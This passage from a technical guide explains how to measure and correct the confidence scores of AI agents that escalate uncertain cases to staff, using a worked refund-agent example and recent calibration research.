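$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - C_i)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $C_i$ is its outcome, 1 or 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets the best expected result by reporting the true chance of being right. It needs no groups. If the scores take only a few values, a team can calculate its calibration and refinement parts exactly:

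$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,a_k(1 - a_k).$$

When the refund agent's confidence is 0.90, for instance, it is right 72% of the time. The calibration part for this group is $0.18^2 = 0.032$ and the refinement part is $0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.202$, for a total of 0.234. Over all five groups, the calibration part is 0.018 and the refinement part is 0.151, so the agent's Brier score is 0.170.

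The constant score of 0.78 has a Brier score of $0.78 \times 0.22 = 0.172$, all of it refinement. The agent's own scores rank the answers, which reduces the refinement part by 0.020, to 0.151. But overconfidence adds back 0.018, so the agent's scores are hardly better than no information. A perfect calibrator would remove the 0.018 and bring the Brier score down to 0.151.

Brier scores from different tasks aren't comparable without a baseline, such as the score an agent would get by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. This baseline is 0.25 on a task where the agent is right half the time and 0.048 on one where it is right 95% of the time. The agent can therefore get a lower Brier score on the second task even if its confidence scores are worse there.

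Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. For each answer, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the score gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[C_i\ln s_i + (1 - C_i)\ln(1 - s_i)\right].$$

A wrong answer adds 0.92 to the log loss sum at a confidence of 0.60 and 4.61 at 0.99. The refund agent's log loss is 0.566, which is worse than the constant score's 0.527. Perfect calibration would lower the agent's log loss to 0.470.

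This sensitivity helps when the shop plans to accept answers only at very high scores, because mistakes at those scores are the ones that matter. But it also gives great weight to a single mislabelled case. One wrong answer at exactly 1.00 makes the log loss infinite, and Jev gave several in Islam's banking test. The Brier score is the safer default for most escalation systems. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also favours it for agents that decide for themselves when to escalate, partly because it can relate the excess cost of their decisions to the error in their probabilities. The paper keeps the ECE as a warning signal.

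### AUROC for the refund agent

The AUROC isolates the ranking. To compute it, the shop pairs each of the 780 right answers with each of the 220 wrong ones, which makes 171,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 107,808 pairs, and the two scores tie in 31,824. Ties count half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{107{,}808 + 15{,}912}{171{,}600} \approx 0.72.$$

The 95% interval is about 0.68 to 0.76, so the ranking is clearly better than chance. The interval's width depends on the number of wrong answers as well as the total, so a shop whose agent made only 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases would get a much wider one.

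An AUROC of 0.72 means escalation can help, but catching most mistakes would require reviewing many cases. If staff reviewed the 200 cases with a confidence of 0.60 or 0.80, they would see 92 of the 220 wrong answers, or 42%. A random sample of 200 cases would contain about 44 wrong answers. The other 128 mistakes have scores of 0.90 or more and would go through unreviewed.

The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including those no one would use, so two agents with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold in use. It also doesn't measure whether the person or model that receives a case will do better than the agent. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* treats this as a separate test, in which a team compares the final decisions with and without escalation.

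### Errors that cross the threshold

For an escalation rule, the size of a calibration error matters less than whether it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. If the shop sets a threshold of 0.80, it is right to accept answers that score 0.99 but are correct 92% of the time. It also accepts answers that score 0.90 but are correct only 72% of the time, and those should go to review.

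*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm with a loss. At a threshold $t$, accepting a wrong answer adds a loss of $t$, and escalating a right one adds a loss of $1 - t$. It is therefore best to accept an answer exactly when its true chance of being right is at least $t$. Each case whose score falls on the wrong side of the threshold adds an expected loss equal to the distance between that true chance and $t$. The table applies this to the refund agent's uncorrected scores.

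| Threshold | Scores on the wrong side | Cases | Extra loss per case, averaged over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.004 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 120 | 0.012 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.90 | 320 | 0.040 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.95 | 500 | 0.054 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 600 | 0.042 |

The ECE is 0.126 in every row, but the extra loss at 0.90 is more than thirteen times the loss at 0.50. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the ECE is an upper limit on this loss. A low ECE therefore means the extra loss is low at any threshold, but a high ECE does not necessarily mean the loss is high. The ECE is also difficult to measure. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a low ECE for every kind of data unless its scores mostly take a limited number of distinct values. The refund agent's five values meet this condition, but token probabilities do not, because they can differ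 in every case.

Their alternative, the cutoff calibration error, looks at ranges of scores instead of single values:

$$\text{cutoff error} = \max_{I}\;\left\lvert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,s_i \in I}(C_i - s_i)\right\rvert,$$

where $I$ can be any interval of scores. For the refund agent's scores of 0.90 and above, the stated confidence implies 762 right answers, but there are only 672. The difference of 90 gives an error of 0.09 for that interval. The full range has the largest error, with 906 expected and 780 actual right answers, so the cutoff error is 0.126, the same as the ECE.

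At every threshold, the avoidable loss is at most twice the cutoff error, provided the loss is measured against corrections that never reverse the order of the scores. A team can estimate the cutoff error even if no score occurs twice, but the formal guarantee is weak for samples of ordinary size. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the bound on the estimation error is 0.71, which rules out almost nothing. A bound of 0.05 would take about 200,000 cases. The bound covers the worst possible data, and estimates are normally much more accurate than it suggests.

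Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object to the restriction on reversing the order. In the earlier example with scores of 0.82 and 0.88, where the higher score had lower accuracy, the cutoff error is 0.05 and the ECE is 0.10. If the same alternating pattern ran over 20 closely spaced scores, the cutoff error would fall to 0.005 while the ECE stayed at 0.10. Rossellini and colleagues had already argued that a sensible person wouldn't carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, so a measure needn't compare real decisions with such rules. That is a good defence for escalation with one threshold, where a dip in the reliability diagram is usually a reason to get a better score or more data. But a team that sees a clear dip shouldn't rely on the cutoff error.

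Another candidate, the distance from calibration, is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. Teams can estimate it well, and tiny changes in the scores barely affect it. This stability is a fault for escalation, where tiny changes can move answers across the threshold. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time and gives its right answers a score of 0.749 and its wrong ones 0.751. Changing every score to 0.75 would make them calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But a threshold of 0.75 accepts every wrong answer and escalates every right one.

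Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the most that anyone could lose by treating the scores as true probabilities, across all decisions whose gains and losses stay within a fixed range. For the refund agent, it lies between 0.054, the largest loss in the table, and twice that. When all scores differ, even calibrated scores seem to cause large losses, because in hindsight there is always a rule that accepts exactly the right answers in the sample.

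Bairaktari and colleagues solve this by rounding the scores to a grid, so that several cases share each value, and choosing the grid's width to match the size of the error. They call the result soft-binned calibration decision loss, or SCDL. It covers every decision rule, including those that reverse the order of the scores. Halving the estimation error takes a little more than four times as many cases, compared with eight times as many for a binned ECE with a comparable guarantee. In their simulations, SCDL continued to track the actual losses where the cutoff error did not.

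But the guarantee applies only if the software rounds the scores before it decides, and the rounding is random, so the same refund could be paid on one run and escalated on the next. A version with fixed rounding avoids this, but small changes in the scores can then change the measure sharply. The guaranteed limit on the loss is four times the SCDL, which is loose unless the SCDL is very small. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and makes similar claims for it. Neither measure has been used much in practice yet.

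A shop with few distinct scores and a known threshold can calculate the extra loss directly, as in the table above, and doesn't need these general measures. They are more useful when scores are continuous or when several teams use the same scores with different thresholds.

The table below includes 95% margins calculated for the refund agent. Other data would give somewhat different margins.

| Measure | Question | Labelled cases |
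|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | At which scores is the agent over- or underconfident? | About 100 per group for ±10 percentage points |
| ECE | How large is the average gap? | Over 10,000 to detect 0.02; with under 500, only gaps above 0.10 (Roelofs and colleagues) |
| Brier score | How good are the scores overall? | 1,000 give ±0.02 |
| Log loss | The same, with more weight on confident mistakes | 1,000 give ±0.06 |
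| AUROC | Do right answers score higher than wrong ones? | 1,000 with 220 wrong give ±0.04; the 100 programming tasks of Kaddour and colleagues gave ±0.12 |
| Extra loss at a threshold | How much do miscalibrated scores cost at this threshold? | About 100 per group near the threshold, more if a group's accuracy is close to it |
| Cutoff calibration error | How large is the error over any range of scores? | 1,000 give about ±0.02; a formal guarantee of ±0.05 takes about 200,000 |
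| SCDL | How much could any decision based on rounded scores lose? | No practical minimum established |

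## Fitting a correction: temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The refund agent is overconfident at all five levels, so a calibrator has to lower every score. The three most common calibrators differ mainly in flexibility. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, Platt scaling has two, and isotonic regression can have as many as there are distinct scores. A more flexible method can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more labelled cases to avoid fitting noise.

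### Temperature scaling

A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right. Statisticians call the natural logarithm of the odds the logit:

$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The logit is zero at a confidence of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a positive number $T$, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability:

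$$\hat{s} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Setting $T = 2$ replaces the odds with their square root. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The refund agent's five levels, from 0.99 down to 0.60, become 0.91, 0.81, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.55, and the ECE falls from 0.126 to about 0.033. Scores move towards 0.5 when the temperature is above 1 and away from it when the temperature is below 1.

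Language models also have a sampling temperature, which uses the same formula for a different purpose. It changes the probabilities of the next word fragment before the model picks one, so it can change the answer. The calibration temperature is applied after the answer is finished and changes only the score. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) ran every model at a sampling temperature of zero and still needed calibration temperatures as high as 57.8. A team that changes the sampling temperature should still refit its calibrator, because the agent may then be right more or less often.

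Software normally fits $T$ by searching for the value with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. For the refund agent this is 1.96, so the round value of 2 is nearly optimal. It reduces the log loss to 0.474, close to the best possible value of 0.470. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the log loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. They also describe the alternative of choosing $T$ so that the average score equals the accuracy, which gives 2.1 for the refund agent.

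Guo and colleagues, who made the method popular in 2017, knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test probabilities. The probabilities pass the test if the best value of $1/T$ is 1, and they "vary too much" if it is between 0 and 1. The refund agent's value is 0.51, so its probabilities vary too much.

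The fit fails if the calibration set contains no mistakes. Log loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fitted calibrator turns every score above 0.5 into 1. An agent that is right 95% of the time has a 21% chance of making no mistakes in 30 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either smoothing the labels slightly or requiring $T$ to be at least 1, so that the calibrator can't make the scores more extreme.

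### Confident models that are usually wrong

A more basic limitation is that no temperature can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Shen proves that temperature scaling can't calibrate a model that always states a confidence above 50% but is right less than half the time.

Since every stated confidence $s$ is above 0.5, every logit is positive. A positive number divided by a positive $T$ is still positive, so every calibrated score $\hat{s}$ is also above 0.5, whatever the temperature. The average calibrated score $\bar{s}$ is therefore above 0.5 as well, while the accuracy $A$ is below it. Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, it is never smaller than the overall difference between average score and accuracy. Therefore

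$$\text{ECE} \;\geq\; \bar{s} - A \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - A.$$

If the model is right 25% of the time, for example, its ECE stays above 0.25 at every temperature. Temperature scaling can at best raise $T$ until all the scores are close to 0.5. In practice the search ends at the highest temperature allowed, so a fitted temperature at the edge of the search range suggests that the method has failed.

The refund agent has this problem at one confidence level, 0.60, where it is right in only 45% of cases. A temperature of 2 lowers the score to 0.55, and no temperature could lower it below 0.50.

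### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds an offset:

$$\hat{s} = \sigma\big(a\,\operatorname{logit}(s) + b\big).$$

The slope $a$ scales the logits as $1/T$ does, and the offset $b$ shifts every logit by the same amount. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $b$ is zero. Fitting the two numbers is an ordinary logistic regression, which minimizes log loss on the calibration set. For the refund agent, $a$ is 0.66 and $b$ is −0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.93, 0.82, 0.73, 0.61 and 0.45, and the ECE is 0.014.

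The offset $b$ lets Platt scaling move scores across 0.5. Even if a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, Platt scaling can set the slope $a$ to zero and choose $b$ so that every answer gets a score equal to the overall accuracy. Those scores are calibrated but useless for escalation. A negative slope would be a more serious warning, because it means the model was right less often when it stated higher confidence.

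Some researchers fit the regression to the stated number instead of its logit. *Pinocchio* (2026), which proposes a fast way to estimate uncertainty, does this for one of its comparison methods. On the refund agent's data, this version gives scores of 0.87, 0.84, 0.79, 0.67 and 0.36, with an ECE of 0.045, which is worse than temperature scaling. The stated numbers 0.95 and 0.99 are close together even though they stand for very different odds, 19 to 1 and 99 to 1. *Pinocchio* also penalizes steep slopes, which would lower the score at 0.99 to about 0.85, although 92% of those answers are right. Anyone comparing published results for "Platt scaling" should check which version each paper used.

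The logit version has a problem with a stated confidence of exactly 1, because its logit is infinite. The usual solution is to replace 1 with a number just below it. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the widely used software library scikit-learn, describes a similar step for temperature scaling, in which the software adds a tiny constant before taking logarithms. The corrected confidence depends on the size of the adjustment. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 1 becomes 0.97 if it is first capped at 0.999, but 0.999 if it is capped at 0.999999. Isotonic regression is safer for an agent that often states 100%, because it doesn't use logits.

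Platt scaling also assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer are a linear function of the model's logit. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time at every stated confidence up to 0.95, and 95% of the time at 0.99. A straight line can't fit that jump, however many labelled cases the team collects.

### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated confidence never goes with a lower chance of being right. It fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The standard algorithm, "pool adjacent violators", starts with the share of right answers at each confidence level. Whenever a level has a lower share than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their combined share.

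Suppose an agent uses five confidence levels, with ten cases at each, and gets 7, 8, 6, 6 and 9 of them right. The table shows the algorithm's steps.

| Step | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share right | 70% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Merge 0.70 and 0.80 (14 of 20) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Add 0.90 to them (20 of 30) | 70% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 90% |
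| Add 0.60 to them (27 of 40) | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 90% |

The algorithm has to recheck lower levels after each merger, because a merger can create a new violation. Here, adding the 0.90 level lowered the combined share below the 70% at 0.60, which forced the last merger. This reduced the five levels to two. Answers with stated confidences of 0.60 and 0.90 now have the same calibrated score, so no threshold can separate them.

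The refund agent's shares already rise with confidence, so the algorithm merges nothing and returns 0.92, 0.84, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.45. The ECE on the calibration set is then zero by construction, so it isn't evidence that the ECE will be zero on new cases.

The main danger of isotonic regression is overfitting to chance results. If the agent is right in all ten cases at its highest confidence level, the calibrator returns a score of 1, although an agent with a true accuracy of 75% would get all ten right about 6% of the time. *Pinocchio* limits calibrated scores to between 0.01 and 0.99. This prevents an infinite log loss, but ten cases are still far too few to justify a score of 0.99.

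Histogram binning is a simpler method that divides the confidence scale into a few groups, of equal width or with equal numbers of cases, and gives every score in a group that group's share of right answers. Nothing keeps the groups in order, so a higher stated confidence can get a lower calibrated score. A small change in confidence can also cause a large jump in the calibrated score if it crosses a boundary. Isotonic regression also uses each group's share of right answers, but it fits the boundaries to the data. With one group per confidence level, the two methods give the same scores for the refund agent.

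| Stated confidence | Share right | Temperature, $T=2$ | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| ECE on the same cases | | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0 |

These errors are all too low, because each method was fitted and measured on the same cases. A fair comparison needs separate test cases, and with only 1,000 cases, the shop could use cross-validation. It would fit each calibrator on 800 cases, measure its error on the other 200, and repeat this until every case had been a test case once. It could then refit the best method on all 1,000. The shop should leave out any cases it used to improve the agent's instructions, because the agent probably does better on those than on new messages, which would make the calibrated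 scores too high.

### Probabilities over several options

Temperature scaling earned its reputation on image classifiers, which give a probability to every possible label. Guo and colleagues tested it on a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. When a model gives each option $i$ a probability $p_i$, the formula is

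$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

As $T$ grows, all the probabilities approach one divided by the number of options. A single stated confidence has only two options, "right" and "wrong", so temperature scaling cannot bring a confidence that starts above 0.5 down below 0.5. With 100 categories the limit is 0.01, so scaling can lower the top probability enough to match the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong.

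In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) trained a network to predict a person's next action in the kitchen from 21 options, so that an assistive device would help only when the prediction was reliable. Although the network was right only 40% of the time, temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.403 to 0.071, Platt scaling to 0.085 and isotonic regression to 0.039.

How far temperature scaling moves a probability also depends on the probabilities of the other options. Suppose a model gives "full refund" a probability of 0.70. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.47 if three other options have 0.10 each, but only to 0.60 if a single alternative has the remaining 0.30. A single stated confidence of 0.70 doesn't show how the remaining 0.30 is divided, so it is scaled as if there were one alternative and always becomes 0.60 at this temperature.

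Matrix scaling is a more flexible version of the formula that lets the logit of each option influence all the others. With 100 categories, it has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, and it raised the ECE of Guo and colleagues' network from 16.5% to 25.5%. It can also change which option has the highest probability. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method of this kind that never does so. This is an advantage for escalation, because the agent has already prepared its answer.

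A team can also ask a language model to write out a probability for every option. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, did this with Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral, and noticed an easy mistake. Temperature scaling software usually expects logits, which it turns into probabilities with a function called softmax. If a team enters the stated probabilities instead, it applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities, and the results are far too even. With $K$ options, the highest possible result before any scaling is

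$$\frac{e}{K - 1 + e},$$

which is 0.73 for two options and 0.04 for 60. The fitted temperature then has to undo this damage. In one example with film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident and needed a temperature above 1, but the faulty procedure gave 0.31.

Wang and colleagues' correction first takes the logarithm of each stated probability, which leads to the formula above. It reduced Claude 2's ECE on sorting requests to a voice assistant from 14.5% to 7.2%, and Mixtral's on recognizing emotions from 16.9% to 4.9%. For Claude 3 Sonnet on the emotion task, it improved the ECE from 7.8% to 3.9% but worsened the log loss from 2.11 to 2.30.

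Wang and colleagues presented the logarithms as an approximation, because nobody can recover a model's exact logits from its probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro have since shown that temperature scaling gives identical results with the logarithms and the logits, so a team that sees only probabilities can use it just as well. But rounding the probabilities loses information. If a model reports 1.00 for one option and 0 for the rest, the formula returns the same numbers at every temperature. Temperature scaling of the published probabilities therefore couldn't have changed Jev's confidence in any answer it gave a 1.0 in Islam's banking test.

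*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) advises teams to record the logits of Laya, a decision model, where possible. It also fits a separate temperature for each kind of question. For choices among eleven or more options, the published probabilities needed a further temperature of 4.20. Laya's software had already applied a temperature of 0.50, so the correct temperature for the logits was 0.50 × 4.20 = 2.10. Any vendor may have already adjusted its probabilities in this way, so a team that fits a correction to them should refit it if the vendor changes its own setting.

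### Results for stated confidence

Most agents report only one confidence score, so the evidence from image classifiers is a poor guide to them. Shen tested calibration on such scores directly, using eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), giving an answer letter and a whole-number confidence score. For each of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, Shen fitted the calibrators on 200 questions and tested them on the rest, 1,271 for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the right one always came first in the original file.

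The table shows the average ECE on the test questions, calculated from Shen's results for the individual combinations.

| Combinations | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% (13) | 0.199 | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Accuracy below 50% (9) | 0.550 | 0.198 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| All (22) | 0.343 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.051 |

Temperature scaling did badly mainly where the proof implies it would. In eight combinations, all with accuracy below 50%, the temperature search reached its upper limit of 100. For the smallest Gemma model on the science questions, the ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. Shen chose temperatures to minimize the ECE instead of the log loss, which if anything favoured temperature scaling in this comparison.

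Shen overstates some of the results. Shen states in the abstract that eight combinations are within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum, but only five are, and the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it. Temperature scaling also had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six combinations, mostly by small margins and mostly where accuracy was above 50%. For the largest Qwen model on the science questions, all three methods made calibration slightly worse, because the uncorrected ECE was only 0.023.

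Platt scaling and isotonic regression were about equally accurate, but Platt scaling kept every confidence level, while isotonic regression reduced the average number of levels from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases isotonic regression left a single level, so any threshold would accept every answer or none. The levels probably merged because each had only around ten of the 200 questions and stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy (AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66), so chance often put neighbouring levels in the wrong order.

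The best temperature also varied widely between tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Typical stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 everywhere, regardless of how often the models were right, so the correction depended mostly on how hard the task was. Among the 14 combinations where the search didn't hit its limit, the average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature and 0.072 when each combination had its own. A temperature fitted on someone else's benchmark therefore can't be relied on for a different task, even with the same model.

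Shen used only multiple-choice questions and small models that are now fairly old. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) includes open-ended questions, though its models are also small.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA (open-ended) | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen (open-ended) | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
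| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen (open-ended) | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Shen's proof probably explains the first three rows. If a model is overconfident throughout and its ECE is above 0.5, its accuracy must be below 50%, since confidence can't exceed 100%. On the multiple-choice questions, where the error was much smaller, temperature scaling worked best and histogram binning made calibration worse.

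Results from programming are consistent with this. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or histogram binning changed the ECE by no more than 0.03, while replacing it with temperature scaling could raise the ECE by up to 0.19. The paper concludes that there is usually no need to limit the correction to one adjustable number, because Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case.

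Yang and colleagues give the broadest evidence for isotonic regression. They applied it to three models on seven data sets, using both stated confidence and the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether it could answer the question. The squared error fell in 41 of 42 comparisons. It rose only for gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence on a set of mathematics problems, from an already very small 0.0186 to 0.0216.

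The largest improvements are less impressive than they look. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, isotonic regression cut the squared error of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.467 to 0.027. The model rarely answers these questions correctly, so a calibrator could achieve most of that reduction by giving every question a low score. The scores also predict the model's success over many tries, so the results aren't comparable with Shen's and don't show how well isotonic regression would work on finished answers.

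### Choosing a method

According to scikit-learn's guidance, Platt scaling's S-shaped curve is the better choice for small samples, and isotonic regression should do as well or better with more than about 1,000 cases. But when Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected token probabilities on mathematics questions in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, isotonic regression was often effective with as few as 50 examples. The number needed depended on how difficult the questions were.

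Both can be right, because they set different standards. When confidence is far too high everywhere, a few dozen cases are enough to show that it should come down, and almost any calibrator will reduce the error. Finding out whether a particular confidence level should be corrected to 0.84 or 0.90 takes many more cases. The table gives a rough calculation from the refund agent's data, assuming that the shares in the worked example are the true accuracies. It shows how far each method's scores would typically be from those accuracies, as a root-mean-square error in percentage points. The uncorrected scores are off by 13 points.

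| Labelled cases | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Temperature scaling stops improving early because its remaining error comes from its inability to move a confidence across 0.5, which more data can't fix. Isotonic regression keeps improving and overtakes Platt scaling somewhere above 2,000 cases. With 50 cases, it would be off by about 11 points, hardly better than no correction. An agent with many more than five confidence levels would need more cases before isotonic regression matched Platt scaling.

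When an agent states a single confidence number, Platt scaling on the logit is the best default with a few hundred to a few thousand cases. With fewer than about 100, temperature scaling is more stable if the agent is right well over half the time and the sample contains several mistakes. Isotonic regression suits large samples, agents that often state exactly 100%, and calibration errors that Platt scaling can't fit, such as a sudden jump in accuracy at the highest confidence level. When a model gives probabilities for several options, temperature scaling is a good first choice, and a team can also apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the highest probability alone.

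None of these methods can correct two groups of cases that have the same scores but opposite errors. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence in many languages and found that Llama 3 was well calibrated in English but underconfident on average in the others. Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language tested. A single calibrator for Llama 3 would mix the English cases with the rest and fit neither, so Zhou and colleagues fit one per language, which leaves fewer labelled cases for each. If the refund shop served five languages equally, it would have 200 cases per language and would have to use Platt scaling, even if isotonic regression were better for the full 1,000.

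A comparison of correction methods on test cases should include the uncorrected scores, because correction can make good scores slightly worse. This happened on one task each for the largest Qwen model in Shen's study and gpt-oss-20b in Yang and colleagues' study.

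## What happens to a fixed threshold when scores are recalibrated

If the shop adds a calibrator to the refund agent and leaves the threshold at 0.80, the agent's scores change, and it handles 60% of the cases alone instead of 92%. The calibrator doesn't improve the agent's answers or their ranking. It has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original scores, which the shop may not notice.

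### Why the ranking stays the same

A calibrator is strictly increasing if a higher stated confidence always gets a higher calibrated score. Temperature scaling of a single stated confidence is strictly increasing at every temperature, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever its slope is positive. Shen fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and benchmark and found a positive slope in all of them.

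Let $s_i$ be the stated confidence in case $i$ and $g$ the calibrator. If $g$ is strictly increasing, then for any two cases

$$s_i > s_j \iff g(s_i) > g(s_j).$$

The AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher score, so it can't change.

Coverage and selective risk can't improve either. Take any threshold $t$ on the calibrated scores, and let $r$ be the lowest stated confidence whose calibrated score reaches $t$. Every case with a stated confidence of $r$ or more also reaches $t$, and every case below $r$ falls short. Therefore

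$$\{i : g(s_i) \geq t\} = \{i : s_i \geq r\}.$$

The two rules accept the same cases, so they have the same coverage and selective risk. If no calibrated score reaches $t$, a raw threshold above the highest stated confidence likewise accepts no cases. Conversely, a raw threshold of $r$ corresponds to a calibrated threshold of $g(r)$.

The table lists every way a single threshold can divide the refund agent's 1,000 cases. Each calibrated score is the share of right answers at that level, and the scores range from 0.92 down to 0.45.

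| Raw threshold | Calibrated threshold | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | Above 0.92 | 0% | 0 | – |
| Above 0.95, up to 0.99 | Above 0.84, up to 0.92 | 30% | 24 | 8.0% |
| Above 0.90, up to 0.95 | Above 0.72, up to 0.84 | 60% | 72 | 12.0% |
| Above 0.80, up to 0.90 | Above 0.60, up to 0.72 | 80% | 128 | 16.0% |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.80 | Above 0.45, up to 0.60 | 92% | 176 | 19.1% |
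| Up to 0.60 | Up to 0.45 | 100% | 220 | 22.0% |

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such results with a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. If a model's accuracy is $A$ and its coverage is $c$, then under a perfect ranking all accepted answers are right when $c \leq A$, and a share $A/c$ of them are right when $c > A$. At 80% coverage, the refund agent could reach an accuracy on accepted answers of 0.78/0.80, or 97.5%. It reaches 84%, which leaves a gap of 13.5 percentage points.

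Rabanser and Papernot trace this gap to five sources: cases nobody could predict, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as changes in the data. A strictly increasing calibrator reduces none of these, so the gap stays at 13.5 points. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes the same argument and concludes that only scores that reorder the cases can close the gap.

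### The same threshold on two scales

With a threshold of 0.80 on the raw scores, the agent acts on 920 cases and makes 176 errors. With the same threshold on the calibrated scores, it acts on 600 and makes 72 errors. A raw threshold of 0.95 gives the same result. Keeping the threshold at 0.80 after recalibration sends another 320 cases to staff, of which the agent would have gotten 104 wrong and 216 right.

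A shop that only wanted fewer errors could have raised the raw threshold without calibrating. Calibration lets the shop interpret the threshold as a minimum accuracy, because the agent now acts only at scores where it is right at least 80% of the time. Since 80% is the minimum for each score, the accepted answers as a whole are more accurate, at 88%. Shen interprets a calibrated threshold of 0.9 as an accuracy of about 90% among the accepted answers, but this is too low if many scores are well above the threshold.

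Suppose the shop had tuned its threshold to 0.95 by trial and error on the raw scores. It then adds a calibrator but forgets to update the threshold. The highest calibrated score is 0.92, so the software escalates all 1,000 cases. The same would happen with Platt scaling, where the highest score is 0.93, or with a temperature of 2, where it is 0.91.

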